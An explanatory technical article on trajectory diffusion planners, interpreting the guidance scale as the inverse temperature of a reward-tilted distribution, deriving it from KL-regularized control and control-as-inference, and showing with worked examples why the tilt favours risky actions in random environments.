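# Guidance scale in trajectory diffusion as the inverse temperature of a reward-tilted distribution

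## What is a trajectory diffusion planner, and what does its guidance scale do?

A trajectory diffusion planner is a machine-learning system that controls a robot, real or simulated, by generating a whole course of action at once, much as an image generator produces a whole picture. Engineers train it on recordings of past behaviour, both good and poor, and without steering it generates more behaviour of the same kind. To get better behaviour than the recordings typically contain, they add a term to the generation process that pushes each draft plan towards higher reward. The guidance scale is a number that sets how strongly that term pushes.

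Janner, Du and colleagues introduced the method in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022), naming their planner Diffuser. One of its main uses is offline reinforcement learning, where a system must learn to earn reward from a fixed set of recordings, without experimenting. In theory, the guidance scale can be read as an inverse temperature, a quantity from statistical physics that sets how sharply a probability distribution favours some outcomes over others. On this reading, a planner with a scale of zero imitates its data, and raising the scale makes it favour plans with higher reward more strongly.

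### Trajectories, noise and the score

A trajectory, written τ, is a sequence of states (for a walking robot, things like joint angles and velocities) and of the actions taken in them. Diffuser stores it as an array with one column per timestep:

τ = [ s₀ s₁ … s_T ; a₀ a₁ … a_T ]

The states fill the top rows of the array and the actions fill the bottom rows. In the locomotion experiments of Janner and colleagues, the array covers 32 timesteps. Each timestep has a reward, and the return J(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory.

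To train a diffusion model on such arrays, one takes a recorded trajectory, adds random Gaussian noise to every entry, and trains a neural network to predict the noise from the corrupted array. The amount of noise varies from almost none to enough to erase the original completely. A network that predicts the noise well has in effect learned the score, which is the gradient of the log density of noised data. The predicted noise is approximately the score multiplied by minus the noise level (Ho and Salimans, 2022, *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*). The score at a given array points in the direction in which small changes make the array more typical of noised data fastest.

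Generation runs the corruption backwards. *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) writes each backward step schematically as the sum of a linear term in the current sample, a score term, and a little fresh noise. Repeating this step enough times, starting from pure noise, gives approximately a draw from the distribution that produced the data.

For a planner, the distribution that the diffusion model learns is the trajectory prior, p₀(τ). It is a prior in the Bayesian sense because it describes which trajectories to expect before reward is taken into account. If a robot comes to a fork where nine in ten recorded runs turn left, a well-trained model will turn left in about nine samples out of ten, regardless of what lies to the right. The model learns physical constraints and operators' habits in the same way, so the robot's inability to walk through walls and its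 operators' preference for the left-hand corridor are both regularities in the data.

The prior can also generate trajectories that are not in its training data. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight trajectories, and it generated V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they cross. They attribute this to the network's small receptive field. Each denoising step makes only neighbouring timesteps consistent with each other, and repeated steps make the whole plan coherent.

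### Diffuser's sampling loop

A second network supplies the reward signal by predicting the return from a noised trajectory. Because this network is differentiable, the planner can compute the gradient of its output, ∇J, with respect to every state and action in the plan. This gradient points in the direction in which predicted return rises fastest. The idea comes from image generation. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) used the gradient of an image classifier to push samples towards a class, and found that a larger gradient scale increased fidelity but reduced diversity.

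Diffuser's planning procedure (Algorithm 1 in the paper) takes as input the trained denoiser, the return predictor, a guidance scale α and a covariance Σ for the noise at each denoising step, and runs as follows.

1. Observe the current state of the environment, and fill a fresh array with Gaussian noise.
2. Feed the array to the denoiser, which outputs μ, the mean of the next, slightly cleaner array.
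3. Draw that next array from a Gaussian with covariance Σ, centred on μ + αΣ∇J(μ) instead of on μ.
4. Overwrite the first state in the array with the state actually observed, so that the plan starts where the robot is.
5. Go back to step 2 until the noise is gone (20 rounds in the locomotion tasks).
6. Execute the first action of the finished plan, then return to step 1 and plan again.

The guidance scale α appears only in step 3. At α = 0 the extra term vanishes and the loop samples from the prior, constrained only by the starting state. Janner and colleagues used this setting for one of their tasks, building the tallest possible tower of blocks. The training demonstrations came from a planning program that already built towers, so sampling without guidance was enough to copy it. The robot scored 58.7 on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is a perfectly executed stack.

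A larger α moves the centre of the Gaussian further along the gradient, and within a single step, doubling α doubles the shift. The shift is also proportional to Σ, which shrinks as the plan gets cleaner, so guidance shifts the plan most in the early steps, when it is still noisy. For example, suppose predicted return rises by 10 for each unit increase in one entry of the array. With α = 0.1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the shift is 0.1 × 0.25 × 10 = 0.25, or half a standard deviation. Late in the process, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same α and gradient give a shift of 0.0025, a twentieth of a standard deviation.

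If we multiply a Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ by exp(α g·x), where g is a fixed vector, and normalize, we get a Gaussian with the same covariance and mean μ + αΣg. Step 3 is this formula with the return gradient in place of g, which is why it includes Σ. So for one denoising step, α is the multiplier of return inside an exponential, provided that return is close to linear over the width of the noise.

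### Guidance without a gradient

A second way of steering does without the return predictor. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, trained a planner, the Decision Diffuser, to generate trajectories to order. During training the network sees each trajectory together with its return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A quarter of the time the training procedure replaces the return with a blank, so one network learns both what trajectories look like in general and what they look like at a given return. At planning time one asks for a return of 1. (The Decision Diffuser generates only states. A separate network then works out which action leads from the first state to the second.)

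Asking for a high return turns out not to be enough, because the data are mostly mediocre and, in the view of Ajay and colleagues, the conditional model picks up some of that mediocrity. They therefore used classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans had devised for images. At each step the network makes two noise predictions, one with the requested return y and one with the blank ∅, and the sampler extrapolates from the second through the first:

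ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + ω [ ε(x, y) − ε(x, ∅) ]

Here x is the noised plan and ω is the guidance scale. At ω = 0 the request has no effect, and at ω = 1 the sampler uses the conditional prediction unchanged. Above 1 the sampler extrapolates past the conditional prediction, which strengthens agreement with the request and typically reduces diversity (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*). The Decision Diffuser used values from 1.2 to 1.8, depending on the task. Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so their w = 0 is ω = 1 here.

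By Bayes' rule, the difference between the two predictions represents the gradient of log p(y | x), the log probability that a plan carries the requested label. Scaling this difference by ω would ideally make the sampler draw from the prior reweighted by p(y | τ) raised to the power ω. This weight does not contain return explicitly, so it matches an exponential of return only if the label's probability is itself exponential in return. Janner and colleagues make this kind of assumption. They attach an imaginary yes-or-no variable for "optimality" to each timestep and set the probability of yes to the exponential of the reward.

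### Divergence and temperature

To explain what reweighting a prior means, we need two ideas from outside machine learning. The first is KL divergence, which measures how far a distribution q departs from another, p, by averaging log(q/p) over outcomes drawn from q. If the prior at the fork is 90% left and 10% right, a planner that goes each way half the time has a divergence from the prior of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats.

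The second is temperature. In statistical physics the Boltzmann distribution gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). At high temperature T the energy hardly matters and every state is about equally likely. At low temperature nearly all the probability sits on the states of lowest energy. Put return in place of negative energy, write β for 1/T, and start from the trajectory prior where the physicist starts from equal weights. The result is the reward-tilted distribution:

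pβ(τ) ∝ p₀(τ) exp(βJ(τ))

Let the right-hand corridor pay one unit of return more than the left.

| Inverse temperature β | Probability of turning right | KL divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.96 |
| without limit | 100% | 2.30 |

If the prior gave the right-hand turn zero probability, the tilted distribution would too, whatever the value of β, because the tilt multiplies the prior probability by an exponential. The tilt only redistributes probability within the prior's support, the set of trajectories to which the prior gives positive probability. The same distribution also solves a control problem with a KL divergence penalty for departing from the data. Because β has units of inverse reward, multiplying every reward by ten means β must be divided by ten to keep the distribution the same.

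"Temperature" has another meaning in this literature. Ajay and colleagues combine their guidance with low-temperature sampling, which multiplies the variance of the fresh noise in each denoising step by a factor below one. On one simulated hopping task, a factor of 0.5 gave a normalized return of 111.8, compared with 107.1 with full fresh noise and 104.3 with none. They call this factor α, the letter that Diffuser uses for its guidance scale. It is a different control from 1/β because it makes the sampler less random without using any information about reward.

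### The number in the code

The tilted distribution was still in use in 2025. In *Flexible Locomotion Learning with Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, Huang, Balim and colleagues (2025) built a planner for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, and ran it on the robot's onboard computer at 50 control steps per second. They write its target distribution as the trajectory prior times exp(λR(τ)), restricted to trajectories that respect limits such as the permitted range of a joint. R(τ) is the trajectory's reward, and λ is the same parameter as β.

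The sampling loop resembles Diffuser's. Each step denoises the plan, shifts it by λΣ∇R, forces it back within the limits, and restores the first state. Operators can change R immediately, without retraining. With a reward for standing lower, the robot lowered itself from 25 cm to 18 cm, though its original training data contained no transition between the two heights. In simulation, with one plan drawn at a time, adding the reward gradient cut the penalty for energy use from 0.825 to 0.519. Drawing 100 plans without the gradient and keeping the best reduced it only to 0.626.

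Huang and colleagues also fine-tune the prior on the robot's own simulated runs, keeping only the top-scoring ones and weighting each by the exponential of its return. The fine-tuned prior already favors high-reward trajectories to some degree, so setting the guidance scale to zero would not recover the distribution of the original demonstrations.

None of this determines what value the scale should take, and in practice people tune it. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) lists guidance strength among the settings that depend on the task, and counts not having to set it as an advantage of drawing many plans and selecting one. In Janner and colleagues' derivation of Diffuser, the shift is Σ∇J, with no α, and the target is the prior times exp(J), so β = 1. The α appears in their algorithm, where they set it to 0.1 for most tasks and 0.0001 for one hopping dataset.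 They report that shorter plans needed lower values, such as 0.001 for four-step plans in one running task. If α is β, Diffuser mostly sampled at ten times the temperature its derivation calls for, and in one case at ten thousand times. Differences in the size of returns between tasks might explain some of that spread, but people also tune a step size this way, choosing a value because the sampler works well with it.

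The paper by Huang and colleagues has the same ambiguity in its notation. The text multiplies the gradient by η, a strength that may change between denoising steps, but the algorithm multiplies it by λ, the symbol used in the exponent of the target distribution. Gaussian arithmetic justifies this substitution for a single denoising step with a nearly linear return. But producing a finished plan takes ten or twenty steps, each starting from the previous step's result and using a learned estimate of the return, so it is unclear whether the number in the code is the β in the formula.

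## Why is the reward-tilted distribution the solution of a control problem?

The exponential weight in pβ gives the exact solution to a control problem, which is to find the distribution over trajectories that maximises expected return minus 1/β times its KL divergence from the trajectory prior, measured in nats. Other ways of favouring high returns, such as weighting each trajectory by its return or discarding those below a cutoff, do not generally solve this problem. The result does not involve a sampler, so the meaning of β does not depend on whether a guidance scale equals it.

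In symbols, the problem is to choose the distribution p that maximizes

F(p) = E_p[J] − (1/β) KL(p‖p₀)

where E_p[J] is the average return under p, and β is positive. This is KL-regularized control. A small β makes each nat expensive, so the best p stays close to the prior, and a large β makes departures cheap.

Suppose the prior contains only three trajectories. A has probability 0.90 and return 0, B has probability 0.09 and return 1, and C has probability 0.01 and return 2. Let β = 1. Copying the prior gives an average return of 0.11 with no penalty, so F = 0.11. Always choosing C gives a return of 2, but its divergence from the prior is ln 100, or 4.61 nats, so F = −2.61. Some mixture should give a higher F than either of these.

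### Deriving the solution

Start from the definition of the tilted distribution, including its normalizing constant Z:

pβ(τ) = p₀(τ) exp(βJ(τ)) / Z, with Z = E_p₀[exp(βJ)]

1. Take logarithms and solve for the return: J(τ) = (1/β) log(pβ(τ)/p₀(τ)) + (1/β) log Z.
2. Average both sides over any candidate distribution p: E_p[J] = (1/β) E_p[log(pβ/p₀)] + (1/β) log Z.
3. Subtract the penalty, which is (1/β) E_p[log(p/p₀)]. The p₀ terms cancel, leaving

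F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖pβ)

The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when p and pβ are the same distribution. So pβ is the unique maximizer, and the highest possible score is (1/β) log Z.

In the example with β = 1, Z is 0.90 + 0.09e + 0.01e², or about 1.219. The tilted distribution gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061, and its score is ln 1.219, or 0.198. The formula also gives how much lower any other distribution scores. Copying the prior scores 0.088 lower, which is KL(p₀‖p₁), and always choosing C scores 2.80 lower, which is −ln p₁(C).

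Because pβ maximizes F at β, no distribution with the same divergence from the prior has a higher expected return. If one did, its F would also be higher.

Lu's lecture notes, *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026), prove the result this way for the finished samples of a diffusion model and call β the inverse temperature. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories. Tang (2024), in *Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models via Stochastic Control*, derives the result from a duality formula in large deviations theory, the study of rare-event probabilities. Tang writes α for 1/β, while *Agentic Monte Carlo* uses β for what is 1/β here, so a large β in that paper means a strong pull towards the prior.

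### Where the exponential comes from

The exponential follows from using KL divergence as the penalty. Adding probability to a trajectory τ raises the expected reward by J(τ) and the penalty by (1/β)(log(p(τ)/p₀(τ)) + 1), per unit of probability added. At the optimum, the difference between the two must be the same for every trajectory, since otherwise moving probability from one trajectory to another would raise the objective. So log(p/p₀) equals βJ plus a constant, which means p is proportional to p₀ exp(βJ), the tilted distribution.

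The weight depends on the penalty. In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) consider f-divergences, a broad family of penalties that includes KL. For the α-divergence, another member of the family, they derive a weight that is a power of a linear function of reward, with negative values of that function set to zero. When α = 2, the weight is linear in reward until it reaches zero, so trajectories with low enough reward get zero probability, whereas under KL every trajectory in the prior keeps some probability at any finite β.

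Weighting by return and cutting off low returns also solve control problems, but with a different measure of distance from the data. One reason to prefer KL divergence is that the divergence between two distributions over trajectories is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, just as the return is the sum of the rewards. The problem can therefore be solved one step at a time.

### Conditioning on success

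Bayes' rule leads to the same distribution. Attach to each trajectory a yes-or-no event O, for "optimal", with probability

P(O | τ) = exp(β(J(τ) − J_max))

where J_max is the highest return available. Subtracting it keeps the probability at or below one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a trajectory given that O happened is proportional to p₀(τ) exp(β(J(τ) − J_max)). The factor involving J_max is the same for every trajectory, so it disappears when we normalize, and the result is pβ.

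With β = 1, the three trajectories count as optimal with probabilities 0.135, 0.368 and 1. If 1,000 draws from the prior contain 900 of A, 90 of B and 10 of C, then on average about 122 of the As, 33 of the Bs and all 10 Cs count as optimal. Of these 165, 74% are A, 20% are B and 6% are C, the same proportions as before. *Weber–Fechner law in temporal difference learning derived from control as inference* (2025) defines optimality this way for the value of a state, and describes it as ambiguous when β is small and deterministic when β is large.

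The test is also a sampling method, called rejection sampling, and Tang points out that it works whenever the reward is bounded. The average number of draws needed per accepted trajectory rises with β. In the example, it is about 6 at β = 1 and 94 at β = 5, and it approaches 100 as β grows because C makes up only one draw in a hundred.

*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) is the standard tutorial on this approach. Janner and colleagues took their optimality variables, one for each timestep, from this framework. Levine conditions on every timestep being optimal. The probability that a timestep is optimal is the exponential of its reward, so multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives the exponential of the summed rewards, which is the exponential of the return.

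Levine grants that the exponential may at first seem "peculiar and arbitrary", and justifies it by the distribution it leads to. So the agreement between the two derivations is not independent support for the exponential. One derivation assumes a KL penalty and the other assumes exponential probabilities, and each assumption implies the other. The second derivation adds access to statisticians' methods for approximating conditional distributions.

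Levine's version uses a uniform prior over actions, so the KL penalty is a constant minus the entropy of the controller's choices, and the controller maximizes reward plus entropy. A learned prior fits the same scheme if we add (1/β) log p₀(τ) to the return. This term can be read as a reward for resembling the data, weighted by 1/β.

### From Kalman to language models

The link between control and inference is much older than diffusion models. Levine traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for smoothing noisy measurements could also solve control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. *What is value*, a 2012 review, credits Cooper and Shachter with early methods that replaced reward with an auxiliary random variable, so that maximizing reward became maximizing the likelihood of a desired observation.

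The KL penalty became central in the work of Emanuel Todorov. In 2006 he described a class of problems in which the controller has no separate list of actions. It directly chooses the probabilities of the next state, and pays a KL penalty for departing from how the system would move if left alone. Let v(s) be the best total of future reward minus penalties that the controller can expect from state s. In ordinary control theory, the equation for v (the Bellman equation) contains a maximum over actions, which makes it nonlinear. With the KL penalty, we can apply the result derived above to each step, and the maximum becomes the logarithm of an average:

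v(s) = r(s) + (1/β) log Σ p₀(s′|s) exp(βv(s′))

Here r(s) is the reward in state s, and the sum runs over possible next states s′. Now let z(s) = exp(βv(s)). The equation becomes

z(s) = exp(βr(s)) Σ p₀(s′|s) z(s′)

which is linear in z, so ordinary linear algebra can solve it. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* applies this method to the navigation of a mobile robot. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) uses it to model planning in the brain, with the KL term as the cost of overriding a default policy. That model also requires the controller to avoid any action to which the default policy gives zero probability. This is the planner's restriction to the prior's support.

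Bert Kappen developed a continuous-time version, in which random noise moves the system and the controller adds a push. Here a KL penalty is the same as a penalty on the squared size of the push, which engineers had long used to measure control effort. For this family of problems, *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* (2020) states that optimizing the actions, the next-state probabilities, or the distribution over whole trajectories gives the same solution. Levine's tutorial brought these lines of work together, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) calls it a key reference that continues Todorov's work.

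Researchers soon applied the idea to language models. Developers often fine-tune a language model to score well on a learned model of human preferences, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the optimum is the original model reweighted by the exponential of reward, so fine-tuning approximates a Bayesian update with the original model as the prior. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. The AI safety work *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that a strong penalty corresponds to a small update.

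Korbak and colleagues also separate choosing a target distribution from sampling from it. This separation is useful for planners too, because a guided planner can do badly if its return function misrepresents the task or if its samples do not follow pβ, and these problems need different fixes.

### Denoising as a control problem

So far the control problem has been about the robot's timesteps in the finished plan. Recent work applies KL-regularized control to the denoising steps that produce the plan. The state is then the whole noised array, and the unguided denoiser determines how the array changes by default. The reward is given only after the last denoising step.

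Yang and colleagues set up denoising as one of Todorov's problems, with a controller that reweights the denoiser's transition probabilities and incurs a penalty at each step. Lu solves the corresponding problem for complete denoising runs. The best distribution is the original one with each run's probability multiplied by exp(βJ) and then normalized, where J is the return of the final plan. Runs that end in the same plan τ have the same weight, so their probabilities add up to p₀(τ) exp(βJ(τ)) / Z, with the same β as before.

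Lu shows that, in continuous time, the KL divergence between a guided sampler and an unguided one equals half the expected squared size of the push that guidance adds, measured relative to the sampler's noise and integrated over the run. The divergence therefore grows quickly as guidance gets stronger, since doubling the push at every point quadruples the total if the samples follow similar paths.

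Tang adds the condition that the controller must choose the distribution of the starting noise as well as the push, because some starting points are more likely to lead to high-return plans. Tang proves that the final samples then follow the tilted distribution exactly. Ordinary planners start from the same Gaussian noise whatever the reward. This should matter little if adding noise has almost completely erased the plan, because the starting noise then predicts almost nothing about the result.

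KL adds up over denoising steps, so penalizing each step gives the same distribution of finished samples as penalizing the whole run, as Yang and colleagues show. For other f-divergences, the two distributions generally differ. Yang and colleagues also use the KL case for training. If a new denoiser is trained on samples from the original model, each weighted in proportion to exp(βJ), the best new denoiser generates the tilted distribution without guidance.

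Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, treat the tilted distribution as the shared target of the steering methods they review, including gradient guidance, and attribute the differences between methods to how each approximates it. The control problem defines the best push, but that push is still difficult to compute.

### How return and divergence change with β

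To see what happens across the whole range of β, we differentiate the tilted distribution. The derivative of log Z with respect to β is E_β[J], the average return under pβ, so

dpβ(τ)/dβ = pβ(τ) (J(τ) − E_β[J])

A trajectory gains probability while its return is above the current average, and loses probability once the average has passed it. Multiplying by J(τ) and summing over trajectories gives the first identity:

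dE_β[J]/dβ = E_β[J²] − (E_β[J])² = Var_β(J)

For the divergence, we substitute the definition of pβ into KL(pβ‖p₀), which gives βE_β[J] − log Z. Differentiating produces E_β[J] + β Var_β(J) − E_β[J], and two of these terms cancel:

dKL(pβ‖p₀)/dβ = β Var_β(J)

A variance is never negative, so neither the average return nor the divergence can fall as β rises from zero. Both increase strictly unless every trajectory in the support has the same return. Here are the values for the three constructed trajectories.

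| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean return | Variance of return | KL from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.201 | 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.315 | 0.259 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.268 | 0.598 | 1.46 | 0.52 | 2.49 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.94 | 0.07 | 4.22 |
| without limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4.61 |

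We can check the row for β = 2 by hand. Multiplying the prior probabilities by 1, e² and e⁴ gives 0.900, 0.665 and 0.546, which add up to Z = 2.111. Dividing each by Z gives the three probabilities. The mean return is 0.315 + 2 × 0.259 = 0.83, and the divergence is 2 × 0.832 − ln 2.111 = 0.92 nats. Because the variance is 0.66, raising β from 2 to 2.01 should add about 0.0066 to the mean return and about 0.013 nats to the divergence.

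Dividing the second identity by the first shows that at inverse temperature β, a small further gain in mean return requires β nats per unit of return. Between β = 0 and β = 1, the mean return rises by 0.21 for 0.12 nats, or about 0.6 nats per unit. Between β = 3 and β = 5, it rises by 0.47 for 1.73 nats, or about 3.7 nats per unit. The last gains before pure C require the most nats per unit.

As β increases, the average return always rises, but the probability of a single trajectory can rise and then fall. The probability of B, a mediocre trajectory, more than triples from 0.09 to a peak of 0.32 near β = 2.25, then falls. At the peak, the average return equals B's return of 1, and A and C are equally likely. The variance of the return also reaches its maximum of 0.68 at this point, so the average return is most sensitive to β there.

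The identities also partly explain a pattern that Korbak and colleagues left unexplained. In experiments they cite, a language model's expected reward rose during fine-tuning roughly in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the original model. For small β, the variance of the return stays near its value under the prior, σ². The gain in return is then about βσ² and the divergence about β²σ²/2, so the gain is about σ times the square root of twice the divergence. If returns under the prior follow a Gaussian distribution, this relation is exact for every β. The explanation is only partial because a model in the middle of training need not have a tilted distribution.

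Tilts also add, so treating pβ as a new prior and tilting it with inverse temperature γ gives the original prior tilted by β + γ. A planner's β therefore depends on which distribution counts as the prior. For the fine-tuned prior of Huang and colleagues, the inverse temperatures do not simply add, because discarding low-scoring runs is not an exponential tilt.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation needs Z to be finite. It is whenever returns have an upper limit, as they do for a plan of fixed length with bounded rewards. Z can be infinite when returns have no upper limit and high returns are not rare enough. For example, if returns under the prior follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2, Z is finite only for β below 0.5, and the average return under the tilted distribution grows without limit as β approaches 0.5. When β is 0.5 or more, there is no tilted distribution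 and no best p, because another p always scores higher. A learned return predictor with no upper limit on its output could cause the same problem.

The return must also be a fixed function of the trajectory, one that stays the same as p changes. It does not have to be correct. If J is a predicted return, the derivation holds just as well, and pβ is the best distribution for the prediction. The guarantee that return never falls then covers only the prediction. For any other quantity R, such as the true return, the same differentiation gives

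dE_β[R]/dβ = Cov_β(R, J)

and a covariance can be negative. Suppose that C's true return is −1, although the network predicts 2, and that the predictions for A and B are right. The average true return rises from 0.08 at β = 0 to 0.14 at β = 1, then falls to 0.06 at β = 2 and −0.33 at β = 3. Meanwhile the predicted return keeps rising, as in the table. There is a milder case in language-model training. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports a finding that explicit KL penalties obtain more proxy reward at a given divergence, but no more true reward.

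The last assumption is that p can be any distribution over trajectories, but a neural network can represent only some of them. The formula F(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p‖pβ) still holds for those, so the best of them is the one with the smallest KL(p‖pβ). For example, if a planner has to commit to a single trajectory, its best choice is the most probable one under pβ, which is A at β = 2 and C at β = 3. As β rises, this planner would switch from the worst trajectory to the best and never choose B, although pβ changes smoothly. A robot in a random environment faces a different restriction, because it can choose its actions but not the outcomes of chance events.

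## Does the correspondence survive in a random environment?

The correspondence survives only in part. When chance affects what follows an action, the reward-tilted distribution still maximizes expected return minus the KL penalty, but no robot can produce that distribution, because a robot chooses only its actions. A trajectory also contains states, so multiplying its probability by exp(βJ) makes lucky events more likely along with good decisions.

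Take a gamble with two actions, equally likely under the prior. The safe action pays 1. The risky action pays 3 with probability 0.25 and otherwise nothing, so on average it pays 0.75. At β = 1 the tilt gives the three possible trajectories these probabilities:

| Trajectory | Prior | Prior × exp(J) | Tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, pays 1 | 0.500 | 1.359 | 32% |
| Risky, pays 3 | 0.125 | 2.511 | 59% |
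| Risky, pays 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 9% |

In the tilted distribution, the risky action comes up 68% of the time and wins in 87% of those cases. A planner that samples from this distribution and executes the sampled action also takes the risky action 68% of the time, but wins in only 25% of those cases. Its plans have an average return of 2.09, but it earns an average of 0.83, which is less than the 0.875 it would have earned by copying the data.

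### Policy divergence and dynamics divergence

We can see what went wrong by splitting the KL divergence in two. Once we fix the starting state, the trajectory prior is a product of two kinds of factor:

p₀(τ) = Π π₀(aₜ|sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here π₀ is the policy in the data, meaning the probability of each action in each state, and P is the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the action. A candidate distribution q has a policy π and dynamics P_q of its own. If we take the logarithm of q/p₀ and average it over q, the product becomes a sum:

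KL(q‖p₀) = E_q Σ KL(π‖π₀) + E_q Σ KL(P_q‖P)

The first term measures how much the decisions change, and the second measures how much the odds change. In KL-regularized control over policies, the controller cannot change P, so the second term is zero and the penalty is the first term alone. The tilted distribution can change P as well. At β = 1, its divergence from the prior in the gamble is 0.65 nats, of which 0.07 come from choosing the risky action more often and 0.58 from winning more often. About nine tenths of the divergence therefore comes from a change in the odds, which the robot cannot make.

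The objective F from the control problem shows the same gap. The tilted distribution scores 1.45, but the best score a robot can achieve under the real odds is 0.88. If the robot follows the tilted distribution's policy in the real environment, it scores 0.76, worse than the prior's 0.875.

Levine describes the error as assuming that the agent can also control the dynamics, with a penalty that grows as they move away from the true dynamics. Todorov's controllers have this control by definition, but a robot does not. Diffuser replaces the first state with the observed one, which stops the reward tilt from shifting the plan to a more favorable starting state, but the tilt can still alter every later state.

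Janner and colleagues avoid the difficulty in their problem statement, where the next state is a fixed function of the current state and action, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). Each action then has only one possible outcome, so there are no odds to change. The dynamics term is zero for every distribution within the prior's support, and the control problem over trajectories is the same as the one over policies. (A learned prior will usually give a little probability to next states that the physics forbids, and the tilt can still favour those.)

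Standard benchmarks mostly satisfy this assumption. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) describe the usual simulated locomotion tasks and Atari games as deterministic or nearly so, which they say hides the problem. Diffuser's locomotion scores come from such tasks, so they are little evidence of how it would perform in a random environment. Outside the benchmarks, an environment can be random in itself, or look random because the recorded state omits something that matters. Paster and colleagues give the examples of driving, holding a conversation and navigating an unknown place.

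### Why the tilt favours risk

To find how likely an action is under the tilt, we add up the weights of all its outcomes. The total is proportional to π₀(a) E[exp(βJ)|a], so the tilt in effect values an action at

(1/β) log E[exp(βJ)]

where the average runs over what might happen after the action. For small β, exp(βJ) is roughly 1 + βJ + β²J²/2. Averaging this, taking the logarithm and keeping terms up to β² gives βE[J] + (β²/2)(E[J²] − E[J]²). Dividing by β, we get

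(1/β) log E[exp(βJ)] ≈ E[J] + (β/2) Var[J]

So the tilt adds a bonus for variance, and the bonus grows with β. The risky action has a variance of 1.69, so its value is approximately 0.75 + 0.84β. That exceeds the safe action's value of 1 when β is above about 0.30.

The exact threshold is a little lower. The tilt makes the risky action more likely than the safe one when 0.25e^(3β) + 0.75 > e^β. Writing x for e^β, this becomes (x − 1)(x² + x − 3) > 0, which for positive β means x > (√13 − 1)/2, or β > 0.264. Below the threshold, the tilt favours the safe action only slightly. The executed return peaks at 0.876 near β = 0.14, about 0.001 above the prior's return.

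| β | Risky action under the tilt | Mean return in the plans | Mean return earned | Return earned by KL-regularized control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 53% | 1.42 | 0.867 | 0.883 |
| 1 | 68% | 2.09 | 0.830 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 93% | 2.84 | 0.767 | 0.906 |
| 5 | almost 100% | 3.00 | 0.750 | 0.944 |
| without limit | 100% | 3 | 0.75 | 1 |

The earlier result that mean return never falls as β rises holds here only for the returns in the plans. In this example, the robot's actual returns fall over nearly the whole range of β. KL-regularized control instead weights each action by the exponential of its expected return. Under this rule, the robot takes the safe action 56% of the time at β = 1 and earns a mean return of 0.89, which approaches the best possible return of 1 as β grows.

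Rare disasters are a worse case. Suppose an action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected return is about −8, but its value under the tilt at β = 1 is 1.99, because removing a one-in-a-hundred event incurs a penalty of only about 0.01 nats. Levine makes the same point in general terms, noting that an agent with even a little influence over its dynamics would use it to remove unlikely but extremely bad outcomes of risky actions.

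The quantity (1/β) log E[exp(βJ)] is a standard measure of risk preference. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) call it the exponential utility and treat the multiplier as a risk parameter; the planner is risk-neutral when the parameter is near zero and risk-seeking when it is above zero. Their formulation maximizes over policies separately, so they can send the risk parameter to zero and still get the policy with the highest expected return. The tilted distribution uses a single β both to favor high return and to set the risk preference, so setting β to zero removes both preferences. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues conclude that the types of inference previously used for planning are adequate only where the dynamics have little randomness.

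### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to require the true dynamics and optimize only the policy. Among all the distributions that a robot could produce, this picks the one closest to the tilted distribution, in the sense of KL(q‖pβ). The solution has the form

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[v(s′)]

Here v(s) = (1/β) log Σ π₀(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)) is the best achievable total of future reward minus penalties. Q contains the plain average E[v(s′)], where the tilt has (1/β) log E[exp(βv(s′))]. The controller can still make good actions more likely, but it must value each action by the average of what follows.

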